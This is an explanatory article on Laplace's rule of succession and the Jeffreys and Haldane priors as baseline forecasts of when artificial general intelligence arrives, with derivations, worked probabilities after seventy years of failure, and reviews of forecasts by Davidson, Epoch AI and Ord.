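# Laplace's rule of succession and uninformative priors as forecasts of when AGI arrives

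## Laplace's rule and how it came to be applied to AGI

Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has and has not happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived it in the eighteenth century, and his best-known example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Since at least 2013, some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have used the rule to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive.

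AGI has many definitions. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The definition covers both a single system that does all the tasks and a collection of narrower systems that together do them all.

Most forecasts of AGI start from evidence about the technology, such as what current systems can do and how fast they improve, but Laplace's rule uses none of this. Davidson asks readers to imagine someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop from which historians usually date the field of AI, and who receives only a short annual bulletin. Davidson's bulletin reports how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. The simplest version leaves out the people and the computing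 power, so the isolated person knows only how many years researchers have tried and that they have not succeeded. Davidson intends this person's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives next year as a starting point, which other evidence can then change.

### The sunrise problem

The sunrise example comes from David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would seem ridiculous, although experience is our only assurance of it. Zabell (1989) traces the example from Hume to Laplace in *The Rule of Succession*. Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, had worked out at least some of his results on inferring chances from observations by 1749, and Zabell suspects that he was answering Hume's *Enquiry* of 1748. Bayes died in 1761 without publishing, and his friend Richard Price published the essay in 1764. Price added an appendix about a person new to the world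 who sees the sun disappear on the first night and doesn't know whether it will return. He calculated the odds that its return is more likely than not. Laplace, who seems to have come to the subject independently in 1774, later asked how probable the next sunrise itself was.

Suppose an observer knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past n days. Three sunrises do not justify certainty about a fourth, yet the obvious estimate of its probability, the fraction of past days on which the sun rose, is 100 per cent for any n.

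Laplace treated each day as a trial that ends in either success or failure. He assumed that the chance of success, p, is the same at every trial, and that the trials are independent once p is fixed, so one day's result has no effect on another's. The observer does not know p and spreads belief over its possible values. This distribution is called the prior before the observer takes the trials into account and the posterior afterwards. Under Bayes's theorem, the observer gets the posterior by multiplying the prior weight on each value of p by the probability of the observed results given that value, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one. The chance of success at the next trial is the average of p, weighted by the posterior.

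Laplace illustrates the procedure with a small example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). An urn holds two balls, each of them white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. The urn must therefore hold either one ball of each colour or two white balls. A mixed urn gives two whites in a row with probability 1/4, and an all-white urn does so with probability 1. Laplace initially gave the two possibilities equal weight, so after the draws their probabilities are in the ratio 1/4 to 1, which makes them 1/5 and 4/5. The chance that a third draw is white is therefore 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10.

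For the sun there are infinitely many possibilities instead of two. When we do not know the probability of an event, Laplace wrote, "we may suppose it equal to any value from zero to unity". He gave all these values equal weight. This is the uniform prior: p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. After s successes in n trials, the weight on each value of p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s), and the average of p comes to

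∫ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The right-hand side is the rule of succession. An observer who has seen three sunrises in three days gives the next one a probability of 4/5. After ten out of ten the figure is 11/12.

The same reasoning gives the chance that a run will continue for several more trials. If all n trials so far have gone one way, the chance that the next z trials will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) and so on, which simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + z + 1). Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, point out that this equals exactly one half when z is n + 1. An unbroken run of any length therefore has a roughly even chance of lasting as long again. After ten sunrises, for example, the observer should give even odds that the next eleven will all occur.

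One can also remember the rule without integrals by imagining that the observer had already seen one sunrise and one failure to rise before the first day. The probability of a sunrise is then the fraction of successes among all observations, real and imaginary, which is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Davidson, who credits the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, calls the imaginary ones virtual observations. Laplace's uniform prior is equivalent to one virtual success and one virtual failure. With no real data, the probability is one half. The virtual observations make up two of the five observations after three days, but have little effect after a thousand.

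### Indifference, and what Laplace left out

The argument for giving every value of p the same weight starts from Laplace's definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that the cases are equally possible. Laplace also held that when people attribute something to chance, they are only expressing their ignorance of its causes. An observer who knows nothing about the sun has no reason to prefer one value of p to another, and so treats them all as equally possible cases. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. According to Price, Bayes came to doubt that everyone would find his own similar postulate reasonable, and moved his reasons for it out of the mathematics into a separate note.

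The uniform prior can be stated without a hidden chance p, as the belief that every possible number of successes in a fixed number of trials is equally likely beforehand. Over four days, for example, the observer gives probability 1/5 each to zero, one, two, three and four sunrises. Zabell shows that the rule follows from this belief and the assumption that the order of successes and failures doesn't affect their probability. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had obtained the same formula in 1799 for balls drawn without replacement from a finite urn, and the philosopher C. D. Broad published it again in 1918. The formula doesn't depend on the number of balls in the urn. Stating the prior in terms of counts is of some use for AGI, because it gives the same numbers without requiring a "true" annual chance of inventing something, and it is far from clear what that would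 be.

The assumption of indifference has held up less well. Zabell calls it the rule's "Achilles's heel", because it gives any event about which we know nothing a probability of one half at the first trial. George Boole and Johannes von Kries produced counterexamples in the nineteenth century. John Maynard Keynes asked in 1921 whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true. The usual defence was that such examples rely on knowledge that the rule forbids. Zabell thinks this defence would exclude every event we can describe, since anyone who understands the description already knows something about the event. In his view, equal probabilities come from a judgement and cannot follow from ignorance alone. The same point applies to AGI, because anyone who understands the definition at the start of this section already has some idea that AGI is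 hard to build.

Laplace did not consider the sunrise figure a serious forecast. He put the start of recorded history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that one could bet 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again tomorrow. Later writers ridiculed him for this but seldom quoted his next sentence, where he says the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who knows what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now interrupt it. The calculation is based only on how many times the sun has already risen. Price had given a similar warning about his own figures, which apply only to someone who knows nothing about nature.

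Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's chief advocate in England, made the same point in 1847 with a case in which the rule looks too cautious. If someone has examined 100 things of a kind, found that all of them share some property, and has 1,000 left to examine, the rule puts the odds at 1,000 to 101 against all the rest sharing it. De Morgan explained that our actual confidence also draws on other knowledge, above all long experience that nature follows uniform laws, and he called the rule's probabilities "merely minima". Under the rule, the chance of never meeting an exception in an endless run of future trials is zero, however long the record. As Wagenmakers and colleagues recount, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, which in its simplest form assigns half of the prior probability to there being no exceptions. The chance of an exception at the next trial then drops from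 1/(n + 2) to 1/(n + 2)². After ten uniform observations, that is 1/144 instead of 1/12.

The sunrise example has a long record of successes, whereas AI research has a long record of failures to build AGI. An endless run of sunrises therefore corresponds to a world in which nobody ever builds AGI, and Laplace's prior gives that world zero probability. Outside knowledge also works differently. Knowing some astronomy can only make an observer surer that the sun will keep rising, but knowing something about AI might make further failure seem more or less likely, depending on what one knows. De Morgan's description of the rule's figures as minima therefore does not carry over to AGI.

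### The rule in forecasts of AGI

Forecasters usually apply the rule by treating each calendar year as a trial and each year without AGI as a failure. There have been no successes, so s is zero and the chance of AGI in the coming year is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of failed years. If the count begins after the Dartmouth workshop, that chance is now about one in seventy.

People have applied the rule to AGI for different purposes. After a user of the forum LessWrong announced that he was close to finishing an AGI, a commenter in the thread *What probability would you give to FinalState's assertion of having a working AGI?* used the rule to judge his claim, counting about fifty earlier failed projects where other writers count years. Another commenter objected to the uniform prior, and the first agreed but asked where to find a better one. Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at the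 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, used the rule in their 2013 working paper *Predicting AGI* as one argument for a Pareto distribution, a probability curve with a long tail. According to MIRI's *New Paper* announcement, they wanted to predict when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains, which they compared to an aircraft starting to taxi, rather than when AGI itself will arrive. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris used the rule in a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about his reasons for working on AI safety, where he needed a rough view of timelines. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, an entry in an online wiki, reduces the argument to about sixty years of trying and no AGI. Davidson wrote his report for the grant-maker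 Open Philanthropy, which wanted to anticipate advanced AI in order to reduce its risks. He treated the rule as the simplest member of a family of priors and looked for a better one, mainly because of the chance that Laplace's prior gives to success in the first year. The philosopher Toby Ord, who commented on a draft of the report, has also discussed the rule in an unpublished article. In *A Time-Invariant Version of Laplace's Rule* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI had the narrower aim of finding a form of the rule that gives the same answer whether one counts in years or in months. Davidson later wrote a short post on the rule's limitations, because he had seen people apply it to nuclear war as well as to AGI and wanted a plain statement he could point them to.

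## Counting from 1956: one chance in about seventy a year

If the first trial is 1957, the first full year after the Dartmouth workshop, then 2026 is the seventieth. With a 1956 start and Laplace's uniform prior, the forecast follows from 70 failures and no successes. A different start date would change the count, and a different prior would change the formula. The figures below count 2026 as a failure, which is a judgement. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, and experts disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

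### The chance for the next year

Let p now be the unknown chance that a year of research produces AGI. For a given p, n years in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which statisticians call the likelihood. The uniform prior has density 1 everywhere, and the area under (1 − p)^n between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the posterior density is

(n + 1)(1 − p)^n,

or 71(1 − p)^70 at the end of 2026.

Seventy failures are strong evidence against high values of p but weak evidence against low ones. The probability of 70 failures in a row is about one in 10^21 if p is 1/2, 49 per cent if p is 1/100, and 93 per cent if p is 1/1,000. The posterior therefore gives a 2.6 per cent chance that p is above 1/20 and a roughly even chance that it is below 1/100.

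The chance that next year fails too is the average of 1 − p under this posterior:

(n + 1) × ∫ (1 − p)^(n+1) dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. What remains is the rule's 1/(n + 2) for success. For n = 70 that is 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent.

Published versions of the calculation differ only in their dates. Davidson counted 64 failures up to the end of 2020 and got 1/66. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to his report, counted 65 and got 1/67. By his later post on the rule's limitations, the count had reached 66, which gives 1/68.

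As Epoch AI points out, the chance of AGI next year is distinct from p. The figure of 1/72 is an average over all the values p might have, and p itself could be far from it. Under the posterior, p has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.07 and 4.1 per cent, a nearly sixtyfold range.

### The chance over several years

The sunrise formula for the continuation of an unbroken run, found by multiplying the chances trial by trial, works for failures too. Sevilla and Erdil apply it to an imaginary region that has gone ten years without an earthquake, where the chance of ten more quiet years is 11/21. In general,

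chance of no success in the next t years = (n + 1)/(n + t + 1).

The posterior gives the same answer in one step. If p is known, the probability that the next t years all fail is (1 − p)^t. Averaging this over the posterior gives (n + 1) × ∫ (1 − p)^(n+t) dp = (n + 1)/(n + t + 1).

Davidson wanted the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, sixteen years after his count stopped. The chance of sixteen more failures was 65/81, or 80 per cent, so the chance of AGI was 20 per cent. (The product printed in his report ends with 81/82, one factor more than sixteen years need, which makes a difference of about one percentage point.) With 70 failures, the chance of no AGI in the next t years is 71/(71 + t):

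| By the end of | Years ahead (t) | Chance of no AGI | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 71/72 | 1.4% |
| 2030 | 4 | 71/75 | 5.3% |
| 2036 | 10 | 71/81 | 12% |
| 2050 | 24 | 71/95 | 25% |
| 2100 | 74 | 71/145 | 51% |
| 2200 | 174 | 71/245 | 71% |

The chance of 1/72 applies only to the next year, because each further year without AGI is evidence that p is low. If AGI has still not arrived in 2060, p is probably low, and the chances for later years have to reflect that. Using 1/72 for every future year, which makes the chance of no AGI after t years 71/72 to the power t, therefore overstates the chance of arrival. The error is small over ten years, 13 per cent instead of 12, but by 2100 the method gives 64 per cent instead of 51.

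The forecast for 2036 has dropped from 20 to 12 per cent since Davidson made it, mostly because fewer years are left. At the end of 2026 the rule still gives an 18 per cent chance of AGI within sixteen years, against 20 per cent at the end of 2020. For a fixed target date, n + t + 1 stays the same as the years pass, so the forecast for 2036 is always the number of years remaining divided by 81. Each year without AGI lowers it by 1/81, or about 1.2 percentage points.

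### Why the annual chance falls, and why it falls slowly

The annual chance under the rule starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two and 1/12 after ten. One more failure now has little effect on the forecast. If 2027 also passes without AGI, the annual chance will fall from 1/72 to 1/73, or from 1.39 to 1.37 per cent, and the chance of AGI by 2100 will fall from 51.0 to 50.3 per cent. Halving the present annual chance to 1/144 would take 72 more failures, the last of them in 2098.

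The annual chance falls even though the model assumes that p is constant. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains this with a radioactive particle of unknown half-life, which is as likely to decay in its thousandth second as in its first. "The change is in the observer", Ord writes, because the longer the particle lasts, the more reason the observer has to think that it belongs to a stable kind.

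He also gives a version without any updating of beliefs, which one can adapt to research. Imagine many research fields, each with its own constant annual chance of reaching its goal, with these chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fields with high chances tend to succeed early, so after 70 years almost all the remaining fields have low chances, and about one in 72 of them will succeed in the following year. Laplace's rule treats AI as a field picked at random from those that remain.

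Davidson argues that it is reasonable for the estimated annual chance to fall as failures accumulate. Someone completely certain that the chance was 1/300 would still believe it after 10,000 years of failed effort, and he thinks nobody should. This argument supports some decline, but not the particular rate that Laplace's rule produces, which depends on the prior. It also doesn't address the possibility that p itself rises as the field advances, which the model excludes by assumption.

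### How long the wait might be

As in the sunrise example, the chance of no AGI falls to one half after n + 1 more years. After 70 failures, the median further wait is therefore 71 years, which puts the median date at the end of 2097.

The expected wait is about as long as the wait so far because the length of the record is the only information about time available. If p were much higher than one in 70, AGI would probably have arrived already. Much lower values also fit the record, but a uniform prior gives them little weight, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance that p is below 1/1,000. Most of the posterior probability therefore falls on values of p for which 70 years of failure is unremarkable, and for those values another 70 would be unremarkable too. The posterior median of p is 0.97 per cent, and if p were exactly that, the median wait would also be 71 years.

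Ord connects the result with the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named it in 1982 after a story about comedians' careers, wrote that a person's past works continue "on the average" for an equal additional amount. Taken literally, "on the average" refers to the mean, but under Laplace's rule the claim holds only for the median. Davidson's paraphrase of the rule, that something which has lasted Y years will last about another Y "on average", needs the same correction.

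The forecast spans a wide range around its median. The rule gives a 5 per cent chance that AGI arrives within 3.7 years, since 3.7/74.7 is about 0.05, and a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than 1,349 years, since 71/1,420 is exactly 0.05. The 90 per cent interval therefore runs from about 4 to 1,350 years, or roughly from 2030 to 3375. Even the middle half of the distribution runs from 24 to 213 years.

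An interval this wide is a poor test of the rule because it is hard to prove wrong. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, makes this point against the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who proposed a nearly identical formula for how long things last. When the musical *Cats* had run for 3,885 days, Gott's rule gave a 95 per cent interval for its remaining run of 100 days to 415 years. Anyone could have guessed a range that wide and been right. Caves thinks critics should look instead at the high probabilities the formula assigns to very long futures. In 1993, for example, it gave the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, one chance in ten of publishing for another 1,107 years.

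For AGI, the corresponding chances are one in five that it takes more than 284 further years and one in ten that it takes more than 639. These are substantial probabilities for a field only 70 years old. They come from low values of p that the failures don't rule out, and the isolated observer has no way to reduce them. Someone who thinks AI research will either succeed or run into a permanent obstacle within a century or two has a reason to reject them, but that reason comes from outside the model.

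### Why the expected wait is infinite

The mean of the distribution, or expected wait, is infinite. For a known p, the mean wait is 1/p years, so it is 100 years if p is 1/100 and a million years if p is one in a million. The mean under the posterior is the average of 1/p, which is infinite because 1/p grows without limit as p approaches zero while the posterior density there stays close to 71.

Adding up the possible waits directly gives the same result. The forum post *An Attempted Derivation of the Lindy Effect* derives the chance that a run of n trials continues for exactly s more and then ends, which is (n + 1)/((n + s + 1)(n + s + 2)). The mean is the sum of each s multiplied by its chance. For large s each term is close to (n + 1)/s, and a sum of such terms grows without limit, though very slowly. With n = 70, waits between 10,000 and 100,000 years add about 163 years to the mean,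 and each further tenfold range adds about the same amount. The writer suspected an error and asked readers to find it. A commenter replied that the result was correct, and that the median and other percentiles remain finite.

Ord notes that the long tail depends on allowing p to be arbitrarily close to zero. If the observer were certain that p is at least one in 10,000, the mean would be about 310 years instead of infinite. The median would hardly move, because the posterior gave the excluded values only a 0.7 per cent chance in total. With a minimum of one in a million, the mean would be about 640 years. The mean therefore depends almost entirely on a choice about tiny values of p, on which 70 years of failure have no bearing. An infinite mean also doesn't imply that AGI will never arrive, since the uniform prior gives that outcome zero probability.

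### The view from 1956 and the view from now

"The chance of AGI in 2027" can mean two things. Davidson's unconditional probability is the chance that someone in 1956 should have given to AGI first arriving in 2027. Davidson's conditional probability is the chance that someone should give to 2027 at the end of 2026, knowing that AGI has not arrived.

For AGI to arrive first in year k of the count, the previous k − 1 years must all fail and year k must succeed. Under the uniform prior, the chance of k − 1 failures in a row is 1/k, and the chance of success after them is 1/(k + 1). The unconditional chance is the product, 1/(k(k + 1)), while the conditional chance is just 1/(k + 1). The year 2027 is number 71:

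- as seen from 1956, the chance is 1/71 × 1/72 = 1/5,112, or 0.02 per cent;
- given failure up to the end of 2026, it is 1/72, or 1.4 per cent.

The conditional chance is 71 times as large because someone in 1956 had to allow for the possibility that AGI would arrive before 2027. This prior gave that possibility a probability of 70/71, or 98.6 per cent, with about half of it on 1957 alone. The 70 failures since then have ruled it out, so the remaining 1/71 is scaled up to 1, which multiplies the probability of each later year by 71.

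The same step updates a forecast made in 1956 to the end of 2026. In 1956, the chance that AGI would first arrive between 2027 and 2036 was 1/71 − 1/81, or about 1 in 575. Dividing this by 1/71, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026, gives 10/81, the 12 per cent in the table. Zabell gives a short proof of the chained formula using this kind of division. The chance of 80 failures in a row is 1/81 and the chance of 70 is 1/71, so the chance of ten more after the first 70 is 71/81.

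Confusing the unconditional chances with the conditional ones can make the rule look much more pessimistic about AGI than it is. The unconditional chance for each year falls roughly as the inverse square of the time since 1956, so on a graph the years around now look negligible beside the late 1950s. The conditional chance falls only in inverse proportion to that time. Anyone planning for the coming decades needs the conditional chances, because they take into account that AGI did not arrive before 2027.

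The forecast also doesn't depend on how much of the observer's pessimism came from the prior and how much from the record of failures. Davidson compares someone who began with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and saw ten failures with someone who began at 1/20 and has seen none. If each prior includes one virtual success, both now give the next trial a 1/20 chance, and both will give 1/30 after ten more failures. Likewise, an observer who has followed Laplace's rule since 1956 holds the same beliefs at the end of 2026 as a newcomer who starts counting then with a prior of one virtual success and 71 virtual failures.

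## Jeffreys, Haldane and the choice among uninformative priors

Laplace's uniform prior is one of several uninformative priors, which express ignorance by a formal rule and use no evidence about the subject. The two best-known alternatives are named after the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. After the same 70 years of failure, Jeffreys' prior gives about half of Laplace's annual chance of AGI, and Haldane's gives zero.

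### The beta family

All three priors belong to the beta family, whose members have a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

Laplace's prior has a = b = 1, which makes both powers zero and the density flat. Each failed year multiplies the density by 1 − p, so after n failures it is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − 1), which is the same formula with b + n in place of b. Similarly, a success would raise a by one. So a and b act as counts of virtual successes and virtual failures, though neither has to be a whole number.

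To find the annual chance, write B(a, b) for the area under the curve between 0 and 1. The average of p is B(a + 1, b)/B(a, b), which integration by parts reduces to a/(a + b). Replacing b with b + n gives

annual chance after n failures = a/(a + b + n).

Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, write the general result as a weighted average. With s successes in n trials, the estimate is

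(a + b)/(a + b + n) × a/(a + b) + n/(a + b + n) × s/n.

The first term contains the prior's estimate and the second contains the observed fraction of successes. For AGI that fraction is zero, so only the first term remains, which is the prior's estimate scaled down by the failures. Under Laplace's prior the result is 1/2 × 2/72, or 1/72.

### Three priors after 70 failures

Jeffreys' prior has half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 0.5/71, or 1/142. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure as before, the chance of ten more failures is 70.5/71 × 71.5/72 × … × 79.5/80, or 93.6 per cent. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 6.4 per cent.

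| Prior | Virtual successes and failures | Chance in 2027 | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance by end of 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 and 1 | 1/72 | 12% | 51% | 2097 |
| Jeffreys | ½ and ½ | 1/142 | 6.4% | 30% | 2237 |
| Haldane | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Haldane's prior has no virtual observations, so its estimate is the observed fraction of successes. This is the naive answer to the sunrise problem, which makes an observer certain after one sunrise that the sun will always rise. The same estimate makes an observer certain from the end of 1957 onward that AGI will never arrive.

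Strictly, the zero is a limit. The density 1/(p(1 − p)) has an infinite area, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call such a prior improper. An improper prior is often harmless, because the data can turn it into a proper posterior. With Haldane's prior, this takes at least one success and one failure. With failures alone, the area near p = 0 stays infinite. If the prior instead has a tiny, equal number of virtual successes and virtual failures, nearly half of the initial belief lies close to p = 1 and nearly half close to p = 0. The first failure almost eliminates the half near p = 1, which leaves the observer almost sure that AGI will never come.

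When a and b are small compared with n, the annual chance is close to a/n. The numerator comes entirely from the prior, because the record affects only the denominator. The number of virtual failures hardly matters in this range. With one virtual success, the chance is 1/72 if there is one virtual failure and 1/71.5 if there is half of one.

A few real successes would make the choice of prior much less important. For a field with seven successes in 70 years, the Laplace, Jeffreys and Haldane priors give chances of success in the next year of 11.1, 10.6 and 10.0 per cent. More failures don't have this effect. After 700 failures and no successes, Laplace's prior would give 1/702 and Jeffreys' 1/1,402, which still differ by a factor of about two.

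Statisticians call a record like this a zero-numerator problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever real information exists, because different uninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. Among the uninformative priors, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen prefer the uniform one in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009). A common objection to Jeffreys' prior for rare events is that its density is infinite at p = 0, so it adds weight to an extreme value that the data already favor. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), Haldane himself appealed to real scientific information in his 1932 paper to justify non-uniform priors.

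### Why indifference does not select one prior

The principle of indifference requires an observer to spread belief evenly but doesn't specify which quantity to spread it over. We can describe how hard AGI is by the annual chance p, the mean waiting time of 1/p years, or the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each can be worked out from the others, so someone who knows nothing about p knows nothing about the other two. Yet an even spread over one is uneven over the rest. Ronald Fisher used this objection against the uniform prior in 1956.

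A uniform prior on p implies strong beliefs about waiting times. It gives a 50 per cent chance that the mean wait is under two years, 90 per cent that it is under ten and 99 per cent that it is under a hundred. It also makes the odds 46 times as likely to lie between 1 to 10 and 1 to 1 as between 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100, although both ranges span a factor of ten.

Observers who have seen the same 70 failures could each claim to be indifferent and still make different forecasts. One who spreads belief evenly over the log-odds gets Haldane's prior, which gives a forecast of zero. Another who spreads it evenly over mean waits from 1 to 1,000 years has a density for p proportional to 1/p² within that range, and gives AGI an annual chance of about 1/360. Extending the range to 10,000 years lowers that chance to about 1/2,200.

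### How Jeffreys' method removes the dependence on scale

Jeffreys looked for a rule that gives the same prior whichever quantity one starts from. *Theory of Probability revisited* (2008) credits his book *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, with the general principle of deriving such priors from the probabilities of the possible data. The derivation uses Fisher information, which measures how well an experiment can be expected to distinguish one value of p from nearby values.

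In 100 yes-or-no trials, the observed fraction of successes typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 5 percentage points if p is 0.5 but only 1 point if p is 0.01. The trials can therefore distinguish 0.01 from 0.02 about as well as 0.50 from 0.54. Fisher information is one divided by the square of this typical error, so for n trials it equals n/(p(1 − p)).

Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. The number of trials affects only the overall scale, which drops out when the total probability is set to one, and the result is

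1/(π√(p(1 − p))).

Jeffreys' prior is the beta prior with a = b = ½. It gives equal probability to intervals of p whose endpoints the data could distinguish equally well. These intervals are narrower near zero, so the prior gives more weight to low values of p than Laplace's does. The chance that p is below 1/1,000 is 2 per cent under Jeffreys' prior and 0.1 per cent under Laplace's.

The rule is independent of scale because relabelling two hypotheses doesn't change how easily we can tell them apart from data. Annual chances of 1/50 and 1/100 are the same pair of hypotheses as mean waits of 50 and 100 years, so each hypothesis gives any possible record the same probability under either label. If q is any smooth relabelling of p, the Fisher information for q is the information for p multiplied by (dp/dq)². Its square root is therefore multiplied by |dp/dq|, which is the factor that converts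 a density for p into a density for q. An observer who starts from p, the log-odds or the mean wait will reach the same forecast of 1/142.

This consistency doesn't mean the prior describes anyone's beliefs. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) notes that people choose it for properties such as invariance, not because they think some values of p are likelier than others. Jeffreys himself moved from seeing priors as unique representations of ignorance towards seeing them as conventions.

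### An experiment that ends with the first success

Fisher information depends on how much data the experiment is expected to produce, and therefore on the rule for stopping it. The values ½ and ½ apply when the number of trials is fixed in advance. Nobody planned to attempt AGI for exactly 70 years, and it is at least as natural to describe AI research as an experiment that runs until it first succeeds.

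Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, give the correction. The information from an experiment with a stopping rule is the information from one trial multiplied by the expected number of trials. If the experiment stops at the first success, that number is 1/p. The information is then

1/p × 1/(p(1 − p)) = 1/(p²(1 − p)),

and its square root gives a prior density proportional to p^(−1) × (1 − p)^(−½).

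This is a beta prior with no virtual successes and half a virtual failure, and it has the same defect as Haldane's. After 70 failures the density is proportional to p^(−1) × (1 − p)^(69.5), which still has an infinite area near zero, so there is no usable posterior. A single success would fix this by raising a from zero to one, but that success would be the arrival of AGI, so the prior cannot be used to forecast it.

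Many statisticians object to any dependence on the stopping rule. Sosa and colleagues illustrate the objection with two experiments that both produce three successes in twelve trials. In one, the researchers planned to run twelve trials, and in the other they planned to stop at the third success. The probability of the data differs between the two only by a factor that doesn't depend on p, so under the likelihood principle both should lead to the same conclusion about p. But Jeffreys' method estimates p as 3.5/13, or 0.27, in the first and 3/12.5, or 0.24, in the second.

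*Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) offers some support for the dependence. It treats an uninformative prior as reflecting how informative the data are expected to be about different parameter values. It compares experiments of fixed length with experiments that run until a set number of events have occurred. For each design, the prior derived for it gave probabilities that matched long-run frequencies better than the other design's prior did.

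A deadline makes the method usable again. If researchers would give up after N years without success, the expected number of trials is (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which stays finite as p approaches zero. After 70 years of failure, the annual chance of success is about 1/280 with a deadline of 1,000 years but about 1/430 with a deadline of 10,000 years, so the forecast depends on when researchers would have given up.

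### How many virtual successes?

The number of virtual successes also determines how the expected wait grows. When n is large, the chance of no AGI in the next t years is close to

(n/(n + t))^a.

With one virtual success (a = 1), this expression is Laplace's n/(n + t), and with half a virtual success (a = ½) it is the square root of that. Setting the expression equal to one half gives a median further wait of (2^(1/a) − 1) × n years, which is about equal to the time already elapsed if a is 1 and about three times as long if a is ½. After 70 failures, the exact calculation for Jeffreys' prior gives a median wait of 211 years.

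Davidson writes that with half a virtual success, something that has lasted Y years should last "about another 2Y years" on average. That figure matches the inverse of the annual chance, here 142 years, not the median wait. Under Jeffreys' prior, AGI has only a 42 per cent chance of arriving within 142 years. Under Laplace's prior, the inverse is 72 years and the median is 71, so the difference is easy to miss.

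Davidson prefers a value between 0.5 and 1 for AGI, for reasons that rest on judgement. He thinks p is more likely to lie between 0 and 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000, which requires a density that rises towards zero and so at most one virtual success. He gives this argument only some weight. His main test is whether the estimate responds sensibly to failure. Suppose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/100. Dividing the top and bottom of a/(a + b + n) by a shows that the annual chance after n failures is 1/(100 + n/a):

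| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

If the annual chance were 1/100, fifty failures in a row would have a probability of 61 per cent, so Davidson thinks that a drop to 1/600 after them is far too large. It would make sense only for someone who knew beforehand that AGI was either very easy or very hard. A hundred failures would be somewhat surprising, at 37 per cent, so he finds a drop to only 1/110 too small. That would suit someone who could compare AGI with many closely similar projects and so had good reason to be confident about its difficulty. He finds the figures for one virtual success the most reasonable, followed by those for one half. He adds, as a possible tiebreaker, that one virtual success makes the arithmetic easier,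 because a first-trial probability of 1/N then means an even chance of success within N − 1 trials.

The record of failures cannot replace these judgements, because of the three priors compared here it most favours the one closest to treating AGI as impossible. Under Laplace's prior, 70 failures in a row had a probability of 1/71, or 1.4 per cent, and under Jeffreys' prior they had a probability of 6.7 per cent. Someone who initially trusted both equally should now put 83 per cent of the weight on Jeffreys' prior, for a combined annual chance of about 1/122. Under a prior with a tenth of a virtual success and a tenth of a virtual failure, the same record had a probability of 32 per cent, because much of that prior's weight was on values of p close to zero. Its annual chance is now 1/702.

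The effect of this choice depends on the first-trial probability, which is one half under both Laplace's and Jeffreys' priors. At that probability, Davidson found that replacing one virtual success with half a success cut his 2020 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20 to 11 per cent. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same change lowered the estimate only from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent, because 64 failures are unsurprising to someone who expected a long wait.

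## Making the answer independent of the time unit

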